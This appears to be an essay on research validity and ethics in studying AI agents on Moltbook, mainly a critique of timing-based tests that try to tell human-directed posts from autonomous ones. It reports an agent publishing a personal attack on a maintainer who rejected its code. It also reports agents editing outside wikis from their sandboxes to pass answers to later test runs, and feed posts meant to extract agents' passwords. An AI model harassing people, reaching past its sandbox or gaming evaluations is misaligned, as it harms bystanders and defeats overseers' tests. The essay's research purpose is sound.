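# Studying deployed AI agents in the wild without their operators' consent: validity and ethics

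## Deployed agents, their operators, and how researchers watch them

An AI agent is a language model run in software that lets it take actions over time, such as posting, browsing or editing files. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Since early 2026, many operators have released agents onto public platforms, and researchers have collected and analysed data on what those agents do, usually without asking the operators. This research is "in the wild" because someone other than the researcher deployed the agent, in a setting the researcher does not control.

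Studying deployed agents lets researchers observe models, instructions and tasks that thousands of people chose for their own reasons, which gives more variety than a researcher's choices in a laboratory. But these people's involvement also makes the results hard to interpret, because the person behind an agent may have shaped its posts a great deal or hardly at all. The data also partly describe people who never agreed to take part in a study. Most of the research so far concerns Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026, where most agents run on a free program called OpenClaw. Both the difficulty of interpretation and the problem of consent depend on how these two systems work.

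### From a configuration file to a public post

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. An operator installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) described people buying computers just to run it but still connecting it to their private email.

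A folder of text files holds much of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. OpenClaw's documentation lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md for the operator's preferences and relationships. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* also lists MEMORY.md, a long-term memory distilled from daily notes. The operator can edit all of these files. When the agent runs, the software assembles them into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with every call.

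Outsiders cannot see that text, which is only one influence on the agent. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, point out that an agent also carries forward its conversations with its operator, and may draw on documents, notes and spreadsheets on the operator's machine. So using the agent shapes it, even if the operator never opens SOUL.md.

To sign an agent up for Moltbook, its operator sends it a link to a file on Moltbook's site. The file is a "skill", a set of written instructions that the agent downloads and follows. The instructions include how to register through the site's API, the interface programs use to exchange data with a service. The agent receives a secret key and a claim link, and passes the link to the operator, who claims the agent by posting a message on X (formerly Twitter). The post proves ownership and publicly ties the agent to a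 person's account. A later copy of the instructions, hosted on LM Studio, has the operator verify an email address before posting.

From then on the agent wakes on a schedule, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. In the version documented in spring 2026, the software sends the model a standard prompt every 30 minutes by default, telling it to read the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, follow it, and reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Moltbook's skill adds an entry to that checklist. Under the January wording that Willison quoted, the agent should fetch a second file from Moltbook's site and follow it if at least four hours have passed since its last visit. No timer enforced this interval, so it depended on the model reading the entry at a later heartbeat, and the model might not follow it. The LM Studio copy has 30 minutes instead of four hours.

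On each visit, the agent reads the feed and may post, comment or vote by sending the API a request with its key. A post has a title, text and the name of a "submolt", Moltbook's equivalent of a subreddit. An agent can nominally publish only one post every 30 minutes.

The operator can intervene at any point in this process. Besides writing the files, the operator can choose a different model for heartbeats, lengthen the interval between them, limit them to certain hours, replace the standard prompt, or wake the agent immediately with one command. The operator can also tell the agent in chat what to post, or dictate it word for word. By default, heartbeats run in the same session as the operator's chat, so a conversation from the morning can still be in the model's context when it posts publicly that afternoon.

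People other than an agent's operator can also influence what it does. Whoever controls the instructions on Moltbook's server can change the behavior of every visiting agent. ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, warns people considering the Moltbook skill about this risk. Any post in the feed may also be someone's attempt to steer the agents that read it.

People could post directly on Moltbook, although Luo and colleagues, going by the platform's documentation, state that they cannot. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of a break in the site's defences, shows that a person with a short script could send the same request an agent sends, and that Moltbook had no way to distinguish the two. In the public record, a researcher sees little more than an account name, a time and some text. The text could come from an unprompted heartbeat, from an operator who asked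 for something about consciousness, or from a person typing at a terminal. Researchers call the last two human direction, or puppeteering, and they call separating them from what the agent does on its own attribution.

OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. According to its upgrade guide, *Heartbeat migration*, old heartbeats become ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own timing and prompt, and a new installation starts with a single check every 30 minutes. Studies from February 2026 that draw conclusions from the spacing of posts depend on a mechanism that current installations no longer use.

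### Moltbook from launch to late 2026

Matt Schlicht had an AI assistant write all of Moltbook's code and opened the site on 27 or 28 January 2026 (accounts differ). By 30 January its front page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a day later agents were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. The site became famous through screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion around crustaceans and declaring hostility to humanity. On 6 February, Huamani (2026) was already reporting in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be posing as agents.

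On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. Wiz had found the same fault independently. A key in the site's public code gave read and write access to the entire live database, because nobody had switched on the rules that should have limited it. The Wiz researchers could read 1.5 million agent keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained credentials for unrelated services. They contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC that evening, and the last fix was in place by 01:00. Until then, anyone could have rewritten any post. Every dataset that covers the site's first days includes that period, and nothing in the posts shows whether anyone altered them.

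The database also held a table of owners, which listed about 17,000 human accounts for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. That average is a poor guide to the typical operator because the site put no limit on registrations, so one person with a script could create hundreds of thousands of agents. Two days later, Luo and colleagues found 17,745 agents that had posted and had a linked X account, about one for each owner in the exposed table. Some operators may still have run fleets of agents, but most of the 1.5 million were probably empty registrations.

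Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February with every agent's key reset, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li later used the interruption to test which agents had been running on their own. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the outage, and the second fits the 44 hours better. Luo and colleagues collected their data on 2 February, during the outage, so either the site still served read requests or one of the dates is wrong.

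Activity peaked the following week. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February and 371,221 posts on 9 February. Of the posts that day, 96% were transactional, mostly short machine-readable messages that claim units of a cryptocurrency token. In February Moltbook also introduced a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but a person can get past it by having a language model solve it.

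Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the site. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. The price is not public. The platform's terms changed after the purchase, which matters for anyone collecting data there.

Moltbook is still running, but with much less activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) provides the best evidence on its recent state, covering the period from launch to 6 October. By the end of that period, agents were publishing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. The number of agents active in a given week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000, and only a few tens of new agents were appearing each day. A researcher who starts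 collecting data now will find a smaller and more settled population than the one most published work describes.

### How researchers collect the data, and how much they get

Nearly all of the large studies draw on Moltbook's public API. A script requests the newest posts at regular intervals, then the comments under each post and the profile of each author. De Marzo and colleagues ran such a crawl continuously for eight months and put the data online for others to use. Ayan did the same over 61 days. Researchers can also download a shared archive instead of running their own crawl. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) presents the best documented one, which covers 78 days up to mid-April.

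None of these is a complete copy. The API returns about 100 comments per request and, according to Ayan, accepts about 100 requests a minute. Ayan's dataset holds 92.8% of the posts that the platform reported and 78.8% of the comments. The missing comments come mostly from posts with thousands of replies, so they are not a random sample. De Marzo and colleagues ran into the same limit. Posts with 100 comments or more make up 0.49% of their collection but carry about 62% of all comments. Those threads may have gaps, so the team excluded them when studying how discussions branch and fade. Their coverage of new posts also fell, from nearly all in the launch weeks to about 85% from June.

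The shared archive covers posts well but comments poorly. Its collector fetches 50 posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that it caught fewer than 10% of the posts on the peak day of 9 February. I doubt that figure describes the published files, because it implies that more than 300,000 posts are missing. The files hold 2.6 million posts, while the platform's own count was 2.36 million on 29 March and growing by roughly 20,000 a day, so a gap that large is not possible. Of the posts that had received at least one comment, however, only 23.8% have any comments in the archive. A network of who replies to whom would therefore look very different if it were built from this source rather than from either of the other two.

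Spam is a further complication. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive replies. These made up only 0.8% of posts but contained about half of all the comments collected.

Figures for the number of agents a study covers range from under ten thousand to nearly three million. They are mostly compatible because they are counts of different things.

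| Agents counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | about 1.6 million | at 2 February | Luo and colleagues |
| Posted at least once | 20,894 | launch to 2 February | Luo and colleagues |
| Present in the posts and comments collected | 55,932 | 14 days | Li |
| Posted five times or more | 9,838 | same 14 days | Li |
| Present in the posts and comments collected | 175,036 | 61 days | Ayan |
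| Posted or commented | 184,909 | launch to 6 October | De Marzo and colleagues |

The number of registered accounts is a poor guide to how many agents are active. De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 active agents, about 12% of registered accounts, but they used the early total of 1.5 million. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* gives roughly 2.8 million by the time of Meta's purchase, and the share is under 7% of that total. Many agents that do post are barely active. In Ayan's data, 28.7% of agents posted exactly once, and the median agent posted three times. Any study that needs a history for each agent, such as Li's study of posting rhythms, therefore covers only a small and unusually busy minority.

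### Observation, linkage and intervention

Studies also differ in what they do to the people and systems involved. Passive observation means recording what agents do without contacting or influencing them. The Observatory collector, for example, reads and stores what the API returns and never posts, comments or votes.

Linkage means joining an agent's record to other data about its operator. Luo and colleagues did this for 10,659 agents, comparing each agent's posts with its operator's posts on X. They contacted no one and used only public pages, but their study of software became a study of identifiable people. Researchers can easily make operators identifiable without much thought. Gautam and colleagues withhold the list of which agents follow which because they worry that clusters could point to a shared operator, yet their table of agents has a column for the owner's X handle.

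An intervention is anything a researcher does that can change what an agent, its operator or its community does. Examples include posting, voting, sending messages and releasing their own agent onto the site. The effects of even a small intervention can spread on a platform like Moltbook, because the agents take in whatever they read and may act on it. Wiz called its review of the site non-intrusive, and the review began with ordinary browsing. A researcher then overwrote a live post with a test notice to prove that outsiders could alter content, and could no longer restore the original once Moltbook had fixed the vulnerability. The exposure was serious and there was a good reason for the test, but it was still an intervention, because it changed someone else's post on a site where agents were reading.

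Researchers might need permission from several parties. The most obvious is the operator, who set up the agent and whose life is most likely to appear in its posts. The platform runs the servers and sets the terms of use, but it can hardly consent on operators' behalf to a study of their private lives. The model provider, the company whose language model produces the text, has a stake when a study reports failures of its product, though the fields in the Observatory archive do not include which model an agent was using.

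Bystanders are the hardest to reach. Willison mentions an OpenClaw agent that bought a car for its operator by negotiating with several dealers over email. The dealers did not set up the agent or join a platform for agents, but if the agent had posted about the negotiation, their emails could have ended up in a research dataset.

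## Telling an agent's own behaviour from its operator's

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's public record shows which posts a person was behind. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from the site's first three days and judged attribution fundamentally ambiguous. In work published on 12 February 2026, Li, of Tsinghua University, argues that the timing of posts reveals operators' involvement, and that operators were behind most of what made Moltbook famous.

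### Li's timing test

If nobody intervenes, the heartbeat should space an agent's posts at fairly even intervals. Operators ask for posts at irregular times, which makes the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Four gaps of four hours each have a CoV of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours, but their CoV is well above 1. Because the measure is a ratio, it puts hourly and daily posters on the same scale.

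Li counted posts but not comments, because an agent can reply as soon as another account mentions it, and those replies would obscure its schedule. Li also excluded gaps of under a second between posts, treating them as duplicate submissions. Li calculated a CoV only for agents with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data.

| CoV | Li's category | Agents | Share of the 9,838 |
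|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| above 2.0 | very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classifies agents that score below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and agents that score above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%), and leaves those in between undecided. People mostly quote the 54.8%, but that figure excludes the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times, which the test can't classify. The 5,387 agents classified as human-influenced are a little under 10% of all agents in the data.

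### How regular is an agent that runs itself?

Li based the thresholds on the usual statistical interpretation of a CoV and had no agents of known type to test them on. A simple calculation, which is not Li's, shows how the thresholds would classify an agent that runs without human intervention.

Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly even intervals and posts at each heartbeat with probability p. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p, so the CoV is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three in four heartbeats. The CoV is 0.71 for an agent that posts at half of them and 0.87 for one that posts at a quarter. Li describes the heartbeat as the agent browsing the feed and then deciding whether to post, so an agent that posts selectively falls in the undecided range between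 0.5 and 1 however little its operator does. Selective posting alone cannot push the long-run CoV above 1, though, so it doesn't explain the 54.8%.

The February shutdown could account for some of it. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole fourteen days, except while the site was down, would have 72 gaps of four hours and one of 48. Its CoV would be 1.11, which would count as human-influenced under Li's thresholds. Even with 80 four-hour gaps, more than fit in the fortnight, the CoV would still be about 1.07. An agent that posted every half hour would have a CoV of about 3.1, because the outage is 88 times its normal gap.

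Li describes only a filter for gaps under a second, so the outage appears to have stayed in the calculation. It affects only agents that posted both before and after it. Li counts 37,130 agents that first posted after 5 February, and none of them has the gap from the outage in its record.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval between visits changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that joined at the restart on 3 February would have avoided the outage but not this change. If it obeyed both versions exactly and posted on every visit, it would have 12 gaps of four hours and then 240 of half an hour by 10 February. Its CoV would be 1.12, so it would be classed as human-influenced even though it had only followed the platform's schedule.

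Missing data can also make a regular agent look less regular. If Ayan's count for 9 February is right, Li's collection lacks a large part of the public record. Li describes its 226,938 posts up to 10 February as complete, but Ayan's count for 9 February alone is far higher. When a crawl catches each of a regular agent's posts with probability q, the intervals between its recorded posts have a CoV of √(1 − q), by the same reasoning as before. A perfectly regular agent would therefore be classed as "mixed" if the crawl caught only half of its posts.

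The opposite error is just as easy to make. A person who writes a script to publish an advertisement every two hours gets a CoV near zero, and so the "autonomous" label, although no model controlled the posting. Li concedes that sophisticated operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but thinks the effort would deter most of them. Running a command on a timer is common, though, and people do it without meaning to deceive anyone.

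The regular group seems to contain many such scripts. The median agent that Li calls autonomous posted 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, while an agent on the four-hour schedule could post six times at most. Some of these agents may have switched to the half-hour schedule after 5 February, but others were probably never following Moltbook's instructions. Li also found that autonomous agents dominated a topic cluster of messages about minting a token called CLAW, which Li calls technical discussions. Scripts seem more likely to have written these messages, given how much of the site's traffic at the time was machine-readable token claims.

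Zerhoudi and colleagues read irregular timing in the opposite way from Li, as a mark of automation. They took the 100 most active agents still running near the end of a 40-day crawl and measured the gaps between all their actions, comments included. For 99 of the 100, the CoV was at least 0.7, which the team classed as irregular. They attributed this to automation because the accounts acted in rapid bursts and then fell silent. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. This doesn't directly refute Li, who left out comments and sub-second gaps. Still, if some of the most irregular accounts on the site are plainly machines, irregularity alone is poor evidence of a person. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) note more generally in *MoltGraph* that human and automated activity both tend to come in bursts.

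### The shutdown as a test

Timing can vary for reasons unrelated to people, such as an unreliable server, so Li compared it with two independent signs of human influence. The first was whether posts contained promotional language, phrases reporting a finished task, or laboured references to being an AI. The second was the operator's X account, such as whether it had any followers. Neither was related to timing. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 in both cases.

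Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate dimensions of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can schedule advertisements. But Li would have found the same result if timing had nothing to do with human involvement. Agreement between the measures would have counted as evidence for the method, so the lack of agreement should count at least a little against it.

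Li's comparison of posts grouped by topic is more favourable. Irregular accounts were concentrated in clusters of repetitive spam. Posts in clusters dominated by irregular accounts averaged 2.8 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 in clusters dominated by regular accounts. However, Li says in one place that a language model scored all 226,938 posts and in another that no such scoring was available for the extended data, so it is unclear which posts the averages cover.

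Li presents the shutdown and the key reset that followed it as the main validation. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li reasons that agents under close human direction returned first because someone was there to reconnect them, and that irregular timing therefore indicates human direction.

Li gives conflicting start dates for the shutdown. In the methods, it runs from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours instead of 44. Li also uses the 31 January time to divide posts into "before" and "after", so if that date is wrong in the code too, a full day of normal posting is counted as "after". Moving the start to 1 February would still leave two findings unexplained. Li records 101 comments by a group of four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down all day,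 and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February.

Li also gives two incompatible accounts of which agents came back first. In the abstract and discussion, Li says the human-influenced agents did. In the results, Li reports that 47.9% of agents were autonomous between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, and explains that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and so resumed before human operators re-engaged. Both percentages could be correct, because Li calculated them over different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. If the reset applied to every agent, as Li says elsewhere, no agent could have returned without a human.

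This undermines the logic of the test as well. How soon an agent came back depended on how soon its operator noticed the outage and dealt with it. An enthusiast who checks on an agent every hour but never tells it what to write would have it running again within minutes, while an operator who dictates a post once a week might take days.

The comparison is also partly circular. If an agent posted before the outage and again within six hours of the restart, its record includes the outage as one very long gap. If it normally posted every few hours, that gap could easily be enough to make it irregular. The agents that came back promptly would therefore tend to look human-influenced even if no operator had written anything. Rerunning the comparison with the outage removed from each agent's gaps would show how much of the 87.7% remains. Li should also explain why the 36.9% baseline doesn't match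 the 54.8% reported as the human-influenced share.

The length of the observation period matters too. Li found 39.3% of agents to be autonomous between 7 and 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the full fortnight. A short period contains no outage and few gaps, so agents look steadier. Extending the data from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share among existing agents by 4.7 percentage points. Li attributes this to irregularity that only shows over time. Alternatively, the label may partly reflect how long Li watched the agents.

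Li acknowledges several weaknesses. The most serious is that nobody has a set of Moltbook posts known to be prompted or unprompted to check the labels against. The collected comments are 11.6% of those posted and over-represent busy threads. The content scores come from a single model, and Li did not test whether another rater would agree with it. Li did the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

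### Six viral themes and four busy accounts

Li's most widely repeated conclusion is about the stories that made headlines. For each of six themes, Li found the earliest post or comment containing a keyword and looked up the timing category of the account that wrote it. Li then compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown, reasoning that content that needed human effort would fade when operators had to reconnect. Li classed a theme as human-seeded if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share of content fell by more than half.

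| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.53-fold | human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, the crustacean religion | irregular | 2.88-fold | human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.48-fold | human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | mixed (0.881) | 7.22-fold | human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | not classifiable | 3.93-fold | suggested by the platform |
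| Secret languages | not classifiable | 1.55-fold | mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the themes' first authors had a timing category, and only 15.3% of classified agents count as autonomous. Four classified agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), or 68% of the time using the 9.2% autonomous share that Li gives for the days before the shutdown. Three of the four first authors were irregular, which is also unsurprising, since a random four would include at least three irregular accounts about 39% of the time.

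The falls in prevalence don't distinguish human-seeded themes from the rest either. Talk of "my human" fell further than talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption of the platform's own suggestions rather than a change in what people were doing. After the restart, promotional posts also rose from 20.1% to 28.0% and casual social posts fell by 59.8%, so a theme could lose share because other kinds of posts made up more of the total.

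The first post containing a keyword is also weak evidence of where an idea started. The keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and those for hostility to humans include the phrase "humans are". The post that Li names as the origin of the consciousness narrative was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an untrained system, but current language models routinely write this sort of essay, with or without being asked. Moltbook's instruction file also suggested that agents start a discussion about AI life. Li attributes "my human" to the platform because the file used similar words, and the case for attributing the consciousness narrative to the platform is nearly as strong.

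Li's conclusion may still be true. Other people found human involvement by tracing individual accounts, which is slower but much more convincing. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who traced several of the most shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

The four accounts responsible for a flood of comments are a stronger case. They wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li collected up to 5 February, or 32.4%, and almost all of these on 5 February itself. The percentage is a share of the comments in Li's collection. Moltbook received about 3.86 million comments over the fortnight, and 131,399 is 3.4% of that. (In the methods Li puts the four accounts' share of early comment activity at 64%, without explaining the difference.)

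On 877 posts where at least two of the four accounts commented, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, from which Li infers that one operator ran all four. The timing is consistent with that, but two unrelated scripts working through the newest posts would also comment close together. Li reports that the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of other accounts, and accepts that this counts against a single operator. The accounts posted more than 118,000 comments in a day, so the comments were certainly not typed by hand.

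Humans can direct activity through a script running at enormous scale, which a method that looks for irregular posting by single accounts isn't designed to detect. Comparing accounts works better. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, found two spam campaigns that way, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. Mukherjee and colleagues look for several agents acting on the same post within a short time, but they caution that their labels are not ground truth, because ordinary enthusiasm for a post can produce the same pattern.

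### Error rates: the experience with Twitter

Researchers faced the reverse problem on Twitter, where most accounts belonged to people and the task was to find the bots. Their best-known tool was Botometer, developed at Indiana University. It was trained on accounts that people had labelled, and it scored new ones on features such as wording, contacts and posting times. Social scientists often chose a cut-off score and counted every account above it as a bot.

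Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested automatic bot detection by tracking the scores of 4,134 accounts for three months. The accounts came from three sets of known bots and two sets of known humans, in English and German. The scores were imprecise, especially outside English, and changed enough over time that even a cautious cut-off misclassified both people and bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser warned that many published studies had probably counted large numbers of people as bots without knowing it.

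The rarer bots are, the larger the share of flagged accounts that belong to people. If a tool correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of people, and 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, it flags 90 bots and 90 of the 900 people, so half of the flagged accounts are human. If only 20 of the 1,000 are bots, it flags 18 bots and 98 people.

The same reasoning applies to Li's 54.8%. Let s be the share of human-directed agents that the test correctly flags, and f the share of self-running agents that it flags by mistake. The true share of human-directed agents is then (0.548 − f) / (s − f). If s is 80% and f is 30%, about half of the classified agents are human-directed. If f is instead 50%, which is plausible given how an outage and a change of schedule affect the CoV, the share drops to 16%. These rates are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones. Without measured rates,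 54.8% is only the share of classified agents that post irregularly, and the share directed by humans could be much higher or lower.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could measure errors because they already knew which accounts were bots and which were human. Li proposes getting similar knowledge from controlled experiments in which the researchers know which agents a person has prompted. Running these experiments on the live site would mean intervening in other people's community by adding agents to it. The alternative is to ask operators for their chat logs, but researchers would then have to deal with the people behind the agents.

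### One agent examined closely: MJ Rathbun

An incident in February 2026 shows how far attribution can get when someone investigates a single agent in detail. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which went by MJ Rathbun, proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the profile displayed the crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because it called for a human contributor. On 11 February, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the account published a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

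*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes the account's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh collected with a reader's help. The activity ran at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack was published 8 hours into that 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running on its own at the time. The pattern rules out one person working at a keyboard for two and a half days, but the operator could still have ordered the attack in a single message, and Shambaugh said it remained unclear whether that had happened. Li's method couldn't settle the question, because it would count a steady rhythm as autonomous whether or not such a message existed.

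Shambaugh also tried to draw inferences from the hours when the account was active. He gave this up because much of the activity was in reply to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake. The same problem could arise on any platform where agents reply to other users.

The operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement published in Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, set its own scheduled reminders and blog often about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an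 open-source developer* adds that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and that the operator switched it between several companies' AI models, so any one company's records would have covered only part of its activity.

Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations of the post. He puts 75% on the agent having written and published it without instruction or approval, citing the speed of the research and writing, the factual errors typical of a language model, the later apology, and the absence of further attacks. He also notes that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes, while the agent's posts used different apostrophes and had a different voice. He puts 20% on the operator having ordered or approved the attack, because the operator is anonymous, has reason to play down their involvement, and left the agent running for six days afterwards. He puts the remaining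 5% on a person pretending to be an agent.

These odds seem reasonable, though the pieces of evidence are less independent than they appear in the list. The persona file in the operator's statement matches the one on the agent's blog, except that the agent's copy is missing some lines at the end. But the operator could post to that blog, so one person may have controlled both sources. Stylistic differences show that a model wrote the attack, but it would also have done so if the operator had asked. One commenter on Shambaugh's post thought the attack did not fit the agent's other writing and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent.

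People tend to drop the uncertainty when they retell the case. Shambaugh opens each of these posts with a summary saying that the agent acted autonomously, although he puts the probability of that at 75%. He also cites Li for the claim that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots. Li's figure was the share of classifiable agents with irregular timing, which doesn't show that anyone was masquerading.

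This case involved a single agent with a public activity log, a motivated investigator and an operator willing to talk, and there is still roughly a one in four chance that the attack was a person's idea. A label based on as few as five timestamps can't be expected to be more reliable.

### Is autonomy a yes-or-no property?

Even if the operator's statement is entirely true, it is not clear that the attack was the agent's own behaviour. The agent's persona file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back and not let anyone intimidate it. Shambaugh calls the attack a predictable, if unintended, consequence of such a file. He also thinks the agent may have written some of the file, since OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down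 had appeared, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so part of its character may have come from what other people's agents wrote there.

The platform also influences what agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Every sample command in the files used the general forum as its destination, and 63.4% of all posts went there. Moltbook had long encouraged agents in these files to vote for good contributions, but almost none did. When voting became an explicit step in the heartbeat checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

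These before-and-after comparisons come from a site where a lot was changing at once, and the team had only four days of data from after the March version. The 48% fall in particular could have other causes. The overall picture is still plausible, because agents fetch these files and follow them. So even when an operator has no involvement in a post, whoever wrote Moltbook's instructions may have determined its timing, its destination and even its subject. Li accounts for this with a category for themes that the platform suggested, but the CoV has no equivalent.

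10a Labs uses the term "delegated agency" for this situation, in which people write the instructions and software carries them out in circumstances those people did not foresee. The term describes this better than "autonomous" or "human-influenced", but it covers nearly every agent on the site, so it doesn't help tell one post from another. Asking who decided each part of a post is more informative.

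| How the post came about | Who chose the moment | Who chose the subject | Who wrote the text | Likely CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat with no recent contact from the operator | schedule and model | model, guided by the persona file, the platform's instructions and the feed | model | anywhere from low to high |
| Operator asks for a post about something | operator | operator | model | high |
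| Operator dictates the post | operator | operator | operator | high |
| Script publishes prepared text on a timer | operator, in advance | operator | operator or model, in advance | near zero |

The timing of posts can show at most who chose when to post, while most of the interest in Moltbook was about who chose the subject. An operator who asks for something about consciousness produces the same pattern of gaps between posts as one who dictates a manifesto, but a researcher can learn something about the model from the text only in the first case. An agent that posts at every heartbeat is just as hard to distinguish by timing from a prepared advertisement on a timer.

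Posts in the heartbeat row also vary in how much the operator influenced them, because a recent chat with the operator can carry over into a post that nobody asked for. Whether this counts as human direction depends on the purpose of the study. The earlier chat spoils the observation for a researcher who wants to know what a model writes when nobody has steered it towards a subject. But if the study is about how agents behave in ordinary use, removing such chats would make the data less realistic.

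Some researchers have responded by claiming less. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how a small number of accounts shape talk about identity on Moltbook, did not check that its accounts were non-human. It limits its findings to text that looks agent-like and draws no conclusions about machines as opposed to people. 10a Labs chose a question for which attribution hardly matters. It classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. An instruction to hand over a password, for example, is dangerous to the agents that read it no matter who wrote it. But a claim that agents founded a religion of their own accord depends on attribution, which the timing data can't establish.

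## What field studies can establish and how far their findings generalise

Field studies are useful even when researchers cannot tell who was behind a particular post. A crawl of Moltbook can show what a large and varied population of agents did, how often and in what order, including behaviour that would probably never have occurred in a laboratory. It is much harder to show from the same data why the agents behaved as they did, or whether other agents would do the same.

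### What laboratories leave out

Some operators on Moltbook wanted to make money, an incentive that laboratory studies usually lack. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents between 27 January and 28 February. Messages from a token-trading scheme made up 57.2% of the posts. The team found token messages in 47 of 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Agents in these communities also wrote 886 posts about the tokens in ordinary language, of which 305 were complaints. Complaints appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the tokens without having received any token messages. Irritated operators may have asked for some of these posts, but an experimenter is unlikely to have planned token spam on this scale to test whether agents would object.

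Field records can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied a few small German wikis that AI agents began editing in May and June 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents on timed series of questions that required figures from public statistics sites. The agents discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they ran, and left answers there for later runs of the same task. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. One such episode proves that agents can do this, however unusual the agents or the site. This episode is unusually well documented because four independent researchers published the full edit history with the wiki operator's help, and the organisation running the agents is known.

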